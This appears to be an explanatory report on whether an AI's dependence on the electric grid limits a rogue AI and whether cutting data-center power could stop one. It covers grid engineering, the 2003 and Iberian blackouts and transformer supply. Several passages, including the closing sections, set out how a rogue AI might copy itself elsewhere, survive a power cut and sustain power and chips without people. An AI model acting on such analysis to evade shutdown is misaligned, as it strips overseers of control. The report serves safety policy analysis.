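# The Electric Grid as a Limit on Rogue AI and as an Emergency Off Switch

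## How AI data centers get their power, and the two claims at issue

Today's large artificial intelligence (AI) systems run on specialized chips in data centers, which are buildings or campuses of buildings that house servers and the equipment to power and cool them. Most data centers get their electricity from the grid, the network of power plants, lines, substations and control rooms that supplies customers. People operate and repair the grid, and they can disconnect a customer from it.

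Two claims about AI safety start from those facts. The dependence claim is that an AI that turned against people would endanger its own power supply, because nobody would remain to run the grid. The power-cut claim is that people could stop a dangerous AI by switching off the electricity to its data centers. Whether these claims hold depends on practical details, such as what equipment stands between a power plant and a chip, and who controls the switches.

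### From the power plant to the chip

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) describes the grid in *Electricity in the US* as a network of substations, transformers and power lines that connect electricity producers and consumers. Most local grids connect to neighboring grids for reliability and trade.

A transformer changes voltage, the electrical pressure that pushes current through a wire. Power equals voltage times current, while the heat lost in a wire grows with the square of the current. So if a transformer raises the voltage tenfold, the same power needs a tenth of the current, and the same wire loses a hundredth as much energy as heat. This makes high voltage better for sending power over long distances. According to a University of Washington brief, low voltage is safer in homes and businesses.

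The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) divides power delivery into three steps: transmission, substation and distribution. Transmission lines carry high-voltage power from the plant over dozens and sometimes hundreds of miles, according to the National Renewable Energy Laboratory (NREL). They end at a substation, a yard with switches, protective equipment and transformers that lower the voltage. Distribution lines, often on wooden poles, carry the power from there to the customer.

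A very large data center usually takes high-voltage power through a substation at or near its own site, rather than from local lines on wooden poles. The heaviest equipment on the route is the large power transformer, which changes voltage between power plants, transmission lines and big customers. These transformers are custom-built, often weigh hundreds of tons, and are in short supply.

*AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the energy losses at each stage between the edge of a data center site and its chips. Wiring on the site loses 2–3%. An uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a set of batteries and converters that bridges short interruptions, loses another 2–4%. The power supplies in each rack, the cabinet that holds the servers, lose 4–6%, and regulators on the circuit boards lose 8–12% as they bring the voltage below one volt for the chips.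 Compounded, these losses mean that 77–85% of the electricity sent toward the chips reaches them. Cooling uses additional electricity.

Someone who wanted to stop the chips could in principle break this path at any point. However, opening a switch at the substation would not stop the racks immediately, because the site's backup batteries and generators take over when the grid supply fails.

Some sites also have on-site generation, meaning their own power plants supply them in normal operation, with or without a grid connection. The International Energy Agency (IEA), in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, estimates that 15 to 27 gigawatts (GW, billions of watts) of on-site gas generation may power data centers by 2030, mostly in the United States. This is an expensive way to get reliable power, because a site that relies on its own gas plants has to build 30% to 70% more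 generation than it needs. The IEA finds that the operators of most data centers still prefer a grid connection.

### Keeping supply and demand equal

Engineers use "load" to mean electricity demand, measured in watts, or the equipment that causes it. A grid stores very little energy compared with what flows through it, so generation has to match load at every moment.

The generators in conventional power plants have heavy rotors that spin in step across an entire region. Their speed sets the grid frequency, the rate at which alternating current cycles (60 times a second in North America, 50 in Europe). When load exceeds supply, the rotors lose some of their energy of motion to cover the gap, so they slow down and the frequency falls. When supply exceeds load, they speed up. Automatic controls correct small imbalances within seconds by raising or lowering the output of some plants.

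When errors are large, however, protective devices disconnect plants or customers to save the equipment, and each disconnection can overload something else. A blackout that spreads this way is called a cascade. If it takes down the whole grid, operators have to do a black start, which means restarting the system from plants that can start without outside power.

AI data centers make it harder to balance supply and demand. According to the IEA, their servers' power draw repeatedly swings by more than half of rated capacity within a second. Too little load causes trouble as well as too much. In July 2026, more than 3 GW of data-center load dropped off the grid around Northern Virginia after a transmission line fault. Voltage rose across the region until operators restored normal conditions, according to Mughees and colleagues.

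No single organization runs all of this. Plant owners, which include private companies and federal bodies such as the Tennessee Valley Authority, run the generators and sell the electricity. A grid operator balances supply and load for a whole region from a control room. PJM covers a large part of the eastern United States, and ERCOT covers most of Texas. Utilities own the local wires and substations, connect customers and send the bills. National Grid's *Where does electricity come from?* reports that the United States has around 3,000 electricity distributors, with more than 150 million customers between them. Regulators set prices and rules. In the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission regulates interstate transmission and wholesale trade, and state commissions regulate most dealings between utilities and their customers.

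Grid operators and utilities already reduce some customers' load when supply runs short. This planned or ordered reduction is called curtailment, and it is meant to protect the grid. In this report, a power cut means deliberately disconnecting electricity to stop computers. Both may use the same switches, but the staff who operate them have practiced only for curtailment.

### How large the sites are

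NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, says its eight-chip DGX B300 server consumes 14.5 kilowatts (kW). Denser systems fill a whole rack, a cabinet about the size of a large refrigerator. One of NVIDIA's newest, the Vera Rubin NVL72, draws 190 to 230 kW.

A data center site needs power for its racks and also for cooling and electrical losses. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI infrastructure, gives a typical ratio of 1.3 between the power of a whole facility and the power of its computing equipment in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). It also equates the power use of a 1 GW site with that of around a million US homes. The table uses both ratios, and its chip counts for the larger sites assume B300 servers throughout.

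| | Power draw | US homes with similar use | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| One server | 14.5 kW | about 15 | 8 |
| One dense rack | 190–230 kW | about 200 | 72 |
| 100-megawatt site | 100 MW | about 100,000 | about 42,000 |
| Gigawatt campus | 1,000 MW | about 1 million | about 420,000 |

Until recently, a 100-megawatt (MW) data center was large. According to slides from the IEA (2025), a large cloud company's typical site uses as much electricity as 100,000 households, and the largest site then under construction would use as much as 2 million.

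Gigawatt AI data center campuses now exist. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, first in November 2026, with about 1,037 MW of computing equipment. xAI's Colossus 2 follows at 946 MW, and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, is next at 824 MW. With Epoch AI's usual allowance for cooling at Amazon's sites, the whole New Carlisle campus would need around 1,240 MW at its peak. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average.

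Epoch AI builds these estimates from satellite images, permits and company statements, and expects about four in five of them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. They measure capacity, which a site does not always fully use. The record capacity for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, and Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin should reach about 2,260 MW of computing equipment in 2028.

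Worldwide totals are usually given as energy used per year, in terawatt-hours (TWh, trillions of watt-hours). The IEA estimates that all data centers used 485 TWh in 2025, up 17% in a year, while consumption at AI-focused sites rose 50%. That total is equivalent to an average draw of about 55 GW. World electricity consumption in 2025 was 28,600 TWh, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*, so data centers used roughly 1.7% of it.

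The IEA now expects data centers to use about 1,000 TWh of electricity a year by 2030, which is double the current level, according to Kitson's *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (2026). The projection comes from the agency's Stated Policies Scenario, which assumes the policies that governments have announced (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026). It is slightly higher than the agency's earlier figure of 950 TWh, or around 3% of world electricity demand.

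A share of 2% or 3% can overstate AI's electricity use, because data centers also run email, banking and hospital records. It can also understate local demand, because data centers cluster in a few places. A campus that uses a tiny fraction of the world's electricity can be one of its utility's largest customers.

### Rogue AI, training and inference

A rogue AI is an AI system acting outside the control of its developers and users in ways they did not intend. Loss of control is a situation in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI system. An AI can go rogue without a loss of control. For example, an AI agent is rogue if it copies itself to a rented server and keeps working after its developer has revoked its access. If the developer finds the server an hour later and deletes the copy, oversight has worked, though late. Loss of control begins when such measures fail. Advocates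 of an emergency power cut have this situation in mind, when software commands no longer work but the machines still need electricity.

How much electricity a data center uses depends on what the AI is doing. Training creates a model by having thousands of chips work through data together for days or months and adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior. Mughees and colleagues cite Llama 3 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 NVIDIA chips. The job would have drawn about 29 MW before cooling even at the per-chip power of a B300 server, which is higher than that of the older chips Meta used.

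Inference, the running of a model after training, takes far less hardware per copy than training does. Llama 3 405B's 405 billion parameters occupy 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, and one B300 server has 2,300 gigabytes of memory on its chips. So a single server drawing 14.5 kW can hold a model whose training occupied the equivalent of 2,000 servers. Epoch AI estimates that a free chatbot uses around 0.6 watt-hours to answer a 100-word message, so the energy that server uses in an hour would cover about 24,000 answers.

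Inference fills large data centers too, because popular services run many copies of a model at once. But for stopping a rogue AI, the relevant figure is the minimum needed to run one copy. Cutting power to a training site can keep a new model from being completed, but to stop a model that already exists, people have to reach every place where a copy runs.

### The claims, premise by premise

The dependence claim is a short argument:

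1. AI systems need electricity from the grid.
2. The grid needs human labor to keep running.
3. Therefore an AI that removed or disabled people would lose its power.

On-site generation is the obvious challenge to the opening premise, but perhaps a weaker one than it looks, since gas plants also need fuel deliveries and mechanics. The argument still holds if "the grid" is replaced with "power equipment that people maintain". It would fail if AI systems and machines became self-sufficient, able to keep power, chips and repairs going without human labor. Timing also matters, because a grid without staff might fail within hours or last for weeks, and an AI might need only a limited period to build replacements.

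The conclusion is less reassuring than people tend to assume, because it covers only an AI that removes or disables people. It does not cover one that steals, sabotages or takes political power while power-plant staff keep working. It also does not show that an AI would hold back, since the prospect of losing electricity would deter an AI only if it foresaw the loss and cared about it. An AI that miscalculated could bring down the grid and itself along with everyone else.

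The power-cut claim needs more:

1. People can locate the hardware on which the AI runs.
2. Someone may lawfully cut the power to it.
3. The cut really stops the machines.
4. The grid survives the sudden loss of load.
5. The cut costs less than the harm it prevents.
6. The AI does not resume elsewhere.

If all six hold, people can stop a rogue AI by cutting its power, and doing so would be worthwhile. This is a demanding requirement even if each one is likely. If each had a 90% chance of being true, independently of the rest, the chance that all six were true would be 0.9⁶, or about 53%.

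In practice they are not independent, and some conflict. Cutting power to more sites leaves the AI fewer places to resume, but it also removes more load from the grid at once and disrupts more hospitals and banks. Cutting power to one isolated campus puts little strain on the grid and is fairly cheap, but it does not affect a copy of the AI in another country.

The two claims are also independent. If an AI's copies ran in dozens of ordinary data centers across several countries without the owners' knowledge, nobody could locate them all, so the power-cut claim would fail. The dependence claim would still hold, because every copy would need electricity that human crews keep flowing. If an AI instead had enough robots to operate and repair power plants, but all its chips were on one campus and it had no copies elsewhere, it could outlast the people who run the grid, so the dependence claim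 would fail. The power-cut claim would hold as long as those people were still there, because they could cut off the campus immediately.

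## How fragile the grid is, and how long it takes to repair

People who call the grid fragile may mean that supply fails often, that a small fault can black out a whole region, or that broken equipment takes a long time to replace. A grid can have one of these weaknesses without the others. In North America, local outages are common but short, and wide blackouts are rare and usually end within days. However, the largest transformers now take two years or more to replace.

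Repair time matters most for the dependence claim, because an AI could wait out a short blackout on backup power. How far a failure can spread matters more for the power-cut claim, because operators who disconnect a large campus do not want to black out the region around it.

### How often supply fails

US customers went without electricity for an average of 11 hours in 2024, according to EIA's *Hurricanes in 2024 led to the most hours without power* (2025). That was the worst year in a decade, but the power was still on about 99.87% of the time. Hurricanes and other major events caused 80% of the lost hours. Without such events, the average is about two hours a year. Customers in South Carolina lost nearly 53 hours on average in 2024, while those in Arizona and Massachusetts lost less than two.

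Most of these interruptions come from damaged wires, often local ones, and few from a lack of power plants. Planners aim for enough generation that supply falls short on no more than one day in ten years, a criterion that *Long-Term Reliability Assessment* (Moura and Hegerle, 2026) also uses to sort regions by risk. *AI Meets Natural Hazard Risk* (Esparza, Li and colleagues, 2025) mapped 2,660 data centers in the United States and found many in areas that had frequent or long outages between 2014 and 2022.

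The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) is a nonprofit that writes and enforces reliability rules for the high-voltage grid. Its 2026 review of the previous year found that the grid was still reliable but had a shrinking margin for error, the American Public Power Association reports. Power plants are part of the problem. NERC's forced outage rate, which measures how much generation is unavailable because of breakdowns, rarely exceeded 8% in the past but reached 9.2% in 2025. Utility Dive notes that coal plants and efficient gas plants drove the increase, and that most large coal units are more than 40 years old. By contrast, NERC (2025) found that transmission line outages had become shorter and less severe.

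NERC's bigger worry is demand. Its latest ten-year assessment, from January 2026, projects that summer peak demand could grow by 224 GW, up from 132 GW in the previous edition. Power Magazine attributes the growth to data centers and AI. Robb (2026), NERC's chief executive, told Congress in March that demand was growing faster than supply, and mentioned close calls such as Winter Storm Fern. Walton (2026) reports in *Fuel constraints could challenge grid this winter, despite resource improvements* that NERC considers the grid somewhat better prepared for the current winter, though parts of the Midwest, the Southeast and New England could run short if extreme weather coincides with bottlenecks in gas pipelines or transmission.

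These are mostly warnings about shortages, which do not have to end in a collapse. Operators can prevent one by cutting power to some customers, as ERCOT did in Texas in February 2021. A cascade is more dangerous because it spreads too fast for operators to do this.

### The N-1 rule, and how a cascade gets past it

Operators run the grid so that it can lose any single component, such as a large generator or a transmission line, and stay within safe limits. Engineers call this the N-1 criterion, where N is the number of components in service.

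Suppose three identical lines, each able to carry 100 MW, deliver 180 MW to a city, with 60 MW on each line. If one fails, its share moves to the other two immediately, because electricity flows along every available path. They now carry 90 MW each, which is within their limits. But if a second line failed, the last one would have to carry 180 MW, almost double its limit. So after the first failure, operators have to reduce the total flow on the two remaining lines to 100 MW or less, which either line could carry alone. They could do this by starting power plants inside the city or disconnecting customers.

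The rule costs money because it leaves part of every line's capacity unused, and it protects the grid only if operators have time to adjust between one loss and the next. It also assumes failures are separate events. If one disturbance makes many plants disconnect at once, the grid loses much more than a single component.

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces the blackout to northern Ohio, where computer failures had left the control room of FirstEnergy, a local utility, without working alarms. From 15:05 that afternoon, high-voltage lines in the area began to fail, some after touching trees that the utility had not trimmed. Each failure pushed more current onto the remaining lines. For an hour, operators could still have prevented a wider blackout. After another important line disconnected at 16:05:57, nobody could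 have stopped the cascade of failures. Within seven minutes it had spread from the Cleveland area across much of the northeastern United States and into Canada.

Automatic protection helped spread the blackout. A relay monitors a line and opens a circuit breaker if something is wrong. Many relays divide voltage by current to get the line's apparent impedance, Z = V/I. A short circuit, such as a line touching a tree, makes the current rise and the voltage fall, so Z drops and the relay disconnects the line. But a badly overloaded grid also has high currents and low voltages, so many relays that afternoon disconnected lines that had no fault. Their current then shifted to other lines and overloaded some of them.

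The blackout affected about 50 million people and 61,800 MW of load. More than 508 generating units at 265 power plants shut down. Even so, it affected only about 10% of the load on the eastern grid, which covers two-thirds of the continental United States and much of Canada. The disturbance weakened with distance, and areas with many high-voltage lines absorbed it. Most of New England separated from the rest of the grid and ran as an electrical island, balancing its own supply and load.

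The Task Force concluded that the blackout was preventable. Its main recommendation was to make the reliability rules mandatory, which Congress did in 2005.

### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

The power systems of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed at 12:33 on April 28, 2025. The blackout was Europe's most severe in more than 20 years, and the first to begin with voltages that were too high. A panel of 49 experts from Europe's grid operators and regulators investigated, and ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission operators, published the results in its *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026).

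Reactive power helps explain why the voltage rose. *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) describes it for readers without a technical background. Coils and capacitors in an alternating-current grid store energy and return it twice in every cycle. Reactive power measures this back-and-forth flow, which does no useful work but affects voltage. By convention, coils absorb reactive power, which lowers the voltage, and capacitors produce it, which raises the voltage.

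A transmission line both produces and absorbs reactive power. The amount it produces depends on the square of its voltage, which stays fairly constant, while the amount it absorbs depends on the square of the current. If the current falls by half, the line absorbs only a quarter as much reactive power but produces about as much as before. Lightly loaded lines therefore push the voltage up. Reactive power is also hard to transmit over long distances, so operators need equipment near the problem to correct it.

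In the half hour before the collapse, power on the Iberian grid swung back and forth in two separate episodes. Operators in Spain and France damped the swings by reconnecting lines and reducing exports, but this left many lines carrying less current, so voltages rose. Voltages were still within Spain's limits 90 seconds before the collapse.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW, and another 208 MW of smaller wind and solar units dropped off |
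| 12:32:57 | A transformer disconnected because of high voltage, which cut off 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | Another 727 MW disconnected |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW disconnected |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnected |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnected, and the blackout was complete |

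Each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, and the loss of its output further reduced the current on the lines. Both effects raised the voltage, which caused more plants to disconnect. Some disconnected at voltages below the limit the rules required them to withstand.

According to Digital Substation, Spain lost 25,638 MW of load and Portugal 5,900 MW. Somewhat more than 2.5 GW of generation, or about 8% of that total, disappeared before the two countries fell out of step. No single loss was very large. The N-1 rule gave little protection because many plants experienced the same high voltage and responded to it in the same way.

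The automatic defenses worked as designed and still failed. When frequency falls, they disconnect customers, which helps if there is too little generation. In Spain the disconnected customers had been absorbing reactive power as well, so removing them pushed the voltage higher. Bialek adds that the collapse would have happened even if these defenses had stayed off. (Disconnecting load can raise voltage in other settings too, as it did when data centers dropped off the Virginia grid in July 2026.)

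Spain had shunt reactors, large coils that operators connect to lower the voltage, and about 58% of their capacity was in use at 12:32. Staff switched the reactors by hand and did not have time to connect the rest. In France, about half of the reactors can connect automatically.

The investigation's findings only partly support the many commentators who blamed renewable energy. Spain's rules required wind and solar plants to absorb reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, rather than adjust it to the voltage. Portugal uses its larger wind and solar plants to control voltage, and it had no voltage problem until the failure spread from Spain. In the panel's simulations, larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, but the added inertia from more heavy spinning generators would not by itself have kept Iberia synchronized with the rest of Europe. Spain has since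 begun to let renewable plants control voltage. Bialek still expects blackouts elsewhere, because engineers do not fully understand how thousands of electronically controlled plants behave together.

### Restarting a dead grid

Most large power plants need electricity to start, because they have pumps, fans and control systems that must run before the generator does. After a total blackout, operators therefore need a black start. The details differ between grids, but the usual order is this:

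1. Operators open circuit breakers to divide the dead grid into sections, so that they can bring back one small piece at a time.
2. A plant that needs no outside power starts up. This is often a hydroelectric plant, where water can turn the turbine as soon as a battery or a small diesel generator has opened the gates.
3. Operators use that plant to energize a line to a larger plant, which can then start its own pumps and fans.
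4. They reconnect customers in small blocks as generation grows. If they add too much load at once, the frequency drops and the island goes dark again.
5. When two islands are running steadily, operators match their voltage and frequency, wait until their cycles line up, and close the breaker between them.
6. They repeat this until the islands have merged and every customer has power.

If a neighboring grid is still running, operators can restore power faster by energizing the dead grid from its border inward. Spain and Portugal used both methods. Red Eléctrica, the Spanish grid operator, says the first substation on the peninsula regained power through the link with France at 12:43, ten minutes after the collapse. Hydroelectric plants began black starts at about the same time, according to Balkan Green Energy News' *Blackout in Spain, Portugal started with 2,200 MW power production loss*.

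After the grid collapsed in Spain and Portugal, attempts to build islands failed in several regions, including Galicia and Andalusia, and operators had to energize those regions from their neighbors. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that the expert panel attributed the difficulties to trouble starting some black-start plants, telephone failures at power plants and local distribution companies, and solar panels that operators could not control, which made small islands hard to balance. Portugal's grid was complete again at 00:22 and Spain's at about 04:00, roughly 12 and 15½ hours after the collapse.

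The panel recommended realistic black-start tests every three years. It also recommended that grid operators and important plants have at least 24 hours of communications that do not rely on public networks. These communications matter because a slow restart can outlast the batteries in substations and telephone systems. Crews then have to visit sites they could previously control remotely, which slows the restart further.

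Restoration took longer in 2003, when some parts of the United States had no power for four days and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. That blackout was about twice as large as the Iberian one by load, though it affected a similar number of people.

Both recoveries were still fast for systems this large, mainly because protective devices had disconnected most of the equipment before it could break. Sensitive relays can make a blackout wider, but they also make it shorter, because crews only have to reconnect working equipment. Repairs take much longer when the equipment is destroyed.

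### Why large power transformers take years to replace

A transformer has two or more coils of wire around a steel core. Alternating current in one coil magnetizes the core, and the changing magnetism creates a voltage in the others. Each coil's voltage is proportional to its number of turns, so raising a generator's 20,000 volts to 400,000 takes twenty times as many turns in the high-voltage coil as in the low-voltage one.

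Utilities order large transformers to fit particular sites. The voltages on both sides have to match the local grid, and so does the impedance, which determines how a transformer shares current with others nearby and how much current flows in a short circuit. The largest transformers weigh about 400 tons, and the size and weight of each have to suit the roads, bridges and railways on the route. As a result, manufacturers make an average of only about 1.3 units of each design, according to Pereira (2026) in *Innovation for the Transformer Supply Chain*. A spare from another utility may not fit, or may take weeks to move.

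A transformer's core needs grain-oriented electrical steel, which steelmakers process so that its crystals line up and it magnetizes easily in one direction. The core's magnetism reverses 120 times a second on a 60-hertz grid, and ordinary steel would waste much more energy as heat. Workers stack the core from thin sheets, and skilled winders build the coils from insulated copper, doing much of the work by hand. The factory then dries the insulation in an oven, seals the assembly in a tank of oil and tests it at higher voltages than it will face in service. Repairing a fault in one winding can require taking the whole transformer apart.

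Few companies can make large transformers. *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US* attributes this to the high cost of building a factory. It was published by Wood Mackenzie, an energy research firm whose surveys are the usual source for figures on this market. In 2023, utilities told GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, that supply was their most pressing problem with large transformers, because manufacturers lacked capacity, workers and materials.

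Waiting times have grown a great deal since 2010:

| Order placed | Typical wait for a large transformer in the US |
|---|---|
| 2010 | 5–12 months from domestic makers, 6–16 months from foreign ones |
| 2021 | About 50 weeks |
| 2024 | 120 weeks on average, and 80–210 weeks for the largest types |
| Spring 2025 | 128 weeks on average, and 144 weeks for those that connect power plants |
| May 2026 | Up to four years |

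The figures up to 2024 come from Reliamag's *The Aging Transformer Fleet*, which takes those for 2010 from a Department of Energy study and the later ones from Wood Mackenzie. The law firm Foley & Lardner reports the 2025 survey, and the 2026 figure is from ESS News' *US transformer market faces severe supply constraints as lead times extend* (2026). The last row gives only the top of the range, and some buyers were already waiting 210 weeks (about four years) in 2024, so it is not evidence of a sharp deterioration. The averages suggest that waits more than doubled between 2021 and 2024 and then grew slowly.

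Wood Mackenzie estimates that power transformer prices also rose about 77% between 2019 and 2025. The Department of Energy gives a much higher figure for particular types of transformer, which cost four to nine times what they did five years earlier.

*Transformer Supply Chain Woes Persist as Energy Demand Grows* (EE Power, 2025) reports that Wood Mackenzie also projected that US supply in 2025 would fall 30% short of demand for power transformers and 10% short for the smaller distribution transformers on local lines. Demand for power transformers had more than doubled since 2019, partly because each large data center campus needs its own power transformers. ESS News expects the gap to last for years. Hitachi Energy is spending more than $1 billion on US production, but its new plant in South Boston, Virginia, will not open until 2028. Siemens is also expanding and has committed $421 million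 to a factory in Charlotte, North Carolina.

Some brokers dispute that there is a shortage. They told Power Magazine that the problem is how utilities buy, and that equipment is available to buyers who look beyond their usual suppliers. Brokers have a commercial interest in this view. Their claim is plausible for common sizes, but less so for a 400-ton machine that only one substation can use.

Most of a 128-week wait for a transformer is probably time spent in a queue rather than time spent building it. In 2010, when factories had fewer orders, a buyer could get a large transformer in 5 to 16 months. That range is a better estimate of how long one replacement would take if a government moved it to the front of the queue, though other customers would then wait longer.

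Utilities can avoid the wait if they have a spare, but GAO found that the cost of buying and moving large transformers prevents some utilities from keeping any. Sharing programs partly make up for this. In the Spare Transformer Equipment Program, which the US utility association runs, each member holds an agreed number of spares and must sell them to another member that loses transformers in a terrorist attack. Grid Assurance, a company owned by several utilities, stores transformers in warehouses for its subscribers. Pereira (2026) also lists research on flexible transformers, which could work at more than one kind of site and would make a shared stock more useful.

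Under the N-1 rule, customers may not notice when a single transformer breaks, because the rest of the grid carries the load while the utility installs a spare or orders a replacement. Repair would be much harder if a war or a severe solar storm destroyed many transformers at once. The first few replacements would come from stock within weeks or months. After that, the pace would depend on how many transformers the factories could make. If a region needed 60 and manufacturers could divert 20 a year to it, the last would arrive after about three years, and some customers would probably have rationed power until then.

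Even this estimate assumes that the factories keep working. US buyers depend heavily on imported transformers, so a disaster confined to North America would leave many of their suppliers unharmed. If the same disaster also stopped factories in Europe and Asia, or the steel mills, ports and railways that serve them, people would have to restart those before anyone could order replacements.

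## Would an AI that removed people lose its power supply?

People did all the work of restoring the grid after the blackouts of 2003 and 2025, and they also make, deliver and install its spare parts. An AI that killed or disabled them would have to do this work itself or manage without grid power. Jeffrey Heninger, writing for the AI research group AI Impacts, concluded that killing everyone would be suicide for an AI. That is probably true of every AI that exists today, but it is less clear how long it will stay true. An AI could prepare to do without people, and companies are already doing some of that preparation for commercial reasons.

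### Heninger's argument

Heninger was answering a passage in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. Yudkowsky wrote that losing a conflict with a very capable AI would look at least as deadly as if "everybody on the face of the Earth suddenly falls over dead" in the same second. Heninger objects that both sides of a conflict can lose. He reasons roughly as follows:

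1. AI systems need electricity from a grid, and people run its power plants.
2. Parts of the grid break, and people make and install the replacements.
3. AI chips wear out after about five to seven years, and new ones come from one of the most complicated supply chains ever created.
4. Much of the knowledge in that supply chain is unwritten. Engineers carry it in their heads and pass it on through apprenticeship.
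5. An AI that killed these people would therefore destroy the system that keeps it running.

Without staff, many power plants would stop within a day or two, while chips would last for years. So the AI's survival would depend on electricity in the first weeks and on chips over the following decade.

The argument also applies to attacks that fall well short of extinction. A disaster that killed a large share of the people who run power plants and pipelines, or kept them at home, could stop the grid while most of humanity was still alive.

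Yudkowsky's sentence, however, follows a claim that a sufficiently intelligent system could easily gain "overpowering capabilities independent of human infrastructure". His AI therefore no longer needs people for upkeep by the time they die. A reader made this point in a comment on *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself*, the version of Heninger's post on the forum LessWrong (TAI stands for transformative AI). The reader added that an AI able to plan such an attack would probably foresee the loss of its power supply. Heninger has thus identified a precondition for Yudkowsky's scenario, independence from human infrastructure, but has not refuted the scenario. They disagree about how hard that independence is to achieve and whether people would see it coming.

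Michael Vermeer of RAND, a US think tank, also concluded that an AI would have to keep operating without human support to cause human extinction. His *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025) describes his team's search for ways an AI could do this. They found several that were conceivable, but all were very difficult. The AI would also have to aim at extinction, control the relevant physical systems, and persuade people to help while hiding its actions. It would need to operate without human support because some people would survive the initial disaster, and an AI that lost power when the grid failed could not continue acting against them as society collapsed.

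### How long power plants run without staff

The most detailed public estimate comes from *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?*, a newspaper column from the mid-2000s. In it, Una answered a reader of *The Straight Dope*, drawing on many months spent in power-plant control rooms. The table gives Una's figures for the four main kinds of plant. The last three rows are rougher and come from Summiz's summary of an essay by Randall Munroe, who draws the webcomic xkcd.

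| Type of plant | Running time without staff | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | 12–18 hours for many plants | Unanswered alarms, or lack of coal in the bunkers |
| Natural gas | 1–3 days | Loss of pipeline pressure, or a fault in the plant |
| Nuclear | A few days to a week | A fault that needs an operator, or failure of the grid |
| Hydroelectric | Days or weeks | Equipment failure |
| Diesel generator | Days to months | An empty fuel tank |
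| Geothermal | A few years | Corrosion |
| Wind | About 3 years | Wear, without servicing |

Coal plants fail early because they need constant attention. Bulldozers push coal from an outdoor pile onto a conveyor, which fills bunkers that hold 8 to 24 hours of fuel. In Una's experience, an operator also has to respond to a critical alarm every one to three hours. A nuclear plant has fuel for 500 days or more, but its reactors shut down automatically when something goes wrong, including when the surrounding grid fails.

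Solar panels need no fuel and can last for decades. But most grid-connected solar systems switch off when the grid fails, partly to protect repair crews from live wires. To keep supplying power, these systems would need batteries and suitable electronics, installed either before or after the failure.

A large grid would fail sooner than its most durable plants, because each plant that stops puts more strain on the others. Una guessed that scattered blackouts would begin within 4 to 6 hours and that most of the United States and Canada would be dark within 24. This is one engineer's untested judgment. When Una wrote, coal supplied about half of US electricity. It now supplies far less, which should help the grid last a little longer. But gas has replaced much of it, and gas plants depend on pipelines that need staff and often electricity. The estimate could easily be wrong by several days,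 but it would be surprising if a continental grid lasted for months.

Where fuel is the limit, the supply would last longer if demand collapsed along with the population. A bunker that holds 24 hours of coal at full output would last 60 hours at 40%, and a reservoir would also drain more slowly. Demand would not disappear immediately, though, because refrigerators, pumps and heaters would keep running in empty buildings. Low demand could also destabilize the grid, because lightly loaded lines push the voltage up, as they did in Spain in April 2025, and the control room would have no staff to lower it or respond to alarms.

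A better objection is that an AI needs only one working power source connected to one working data center, not a continental grid. Una also considered a slower catastrophe in which operators had some warning. They would split the grid into islands, cut off areas that no longer needed power, and disable alarms that might shut a plant down unnecessarily. Hydroelectric plants could then run until an essential part failed, and nuclear plants could run for perhaps a year or more. Coal plants could make their on-site fuel last six months or longer at reduced output, if someone was there to move it.

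An AI that had planned ahead might make some of the same preparations. A gigawatt campus would still need a large power plant, but a few servers could run on solar panels and batteries. The collapse of the grid within a day or so would therefore be fatal to an AI that had made no preparations, but not necessarily to one that had.

### Failures that nobody repairs

Even a well-chosen power source wears out. Suppose, for illustration, that electricity reaches a data center through 20 components, including a turbine, a generator, transformers and circuit breakers, and that the failure of any one stops the supply. If each component has an independent 2% chance of failing in a given year and nobody repairs them, the supply has about a 33% chance of failing within one year and an 87% chance within five.

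The chance that all 20 components survive the first year is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. Over five years it falls to 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. If the data center has a second, independent path, it loses power only if both paths fail. The chance of that in the first year is 0.33 × 0.33, or about 11%, so the chance that at least one path still works is about 89%. After five years, the chance that at least one still works is about 25%.

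Repair makes a much larger difference. If the AI could promptly fix nine out of ten failures, each component's yearly chance of a lasting failure would drop from 2% to 0.2%.

| Supply | Still working after 1 year | Still working after 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| One path, no repair | 67% | 13% |
| Two independent paths, no repair | 89% | 25% |
| One path, nine in ten failures repaired | 96% | 82% |

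Matching the five-year figure in the last row would take about twelve unrepaired paths. An AI with a few competent repair robots would therefore be much better off than one with a lot of spare equipment and no way to fix it.

The model's most important omissions are fuel and operators. A coal plant that shuts down after 18 hours stops long before its transformer would wear out, so the model suits a dam or a solar farm better than most of today's power plants. It also assumes that components fail independently, although a storm or a voltage surge can disable many at once. And it ignores aging, which would make failures more common in later years. All of these simplifications make the figures too optimistic for the AI. The figures are too pessimistic in one respect, because some failures would only reduce the supply, and an AI could keep running on less power.

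### Learning the necessary skills afterwards

An AI might accept these odds if it expected to learn repair and manufacturing before its equipment failed. Of all its equipment, chips are what it could go longest without manufacturing. Running a model takes far less hardware than training one, so the AI could keep most of the world's existing chips as spares, including new ones still in warehouses, and might not need a chip factory for many years.

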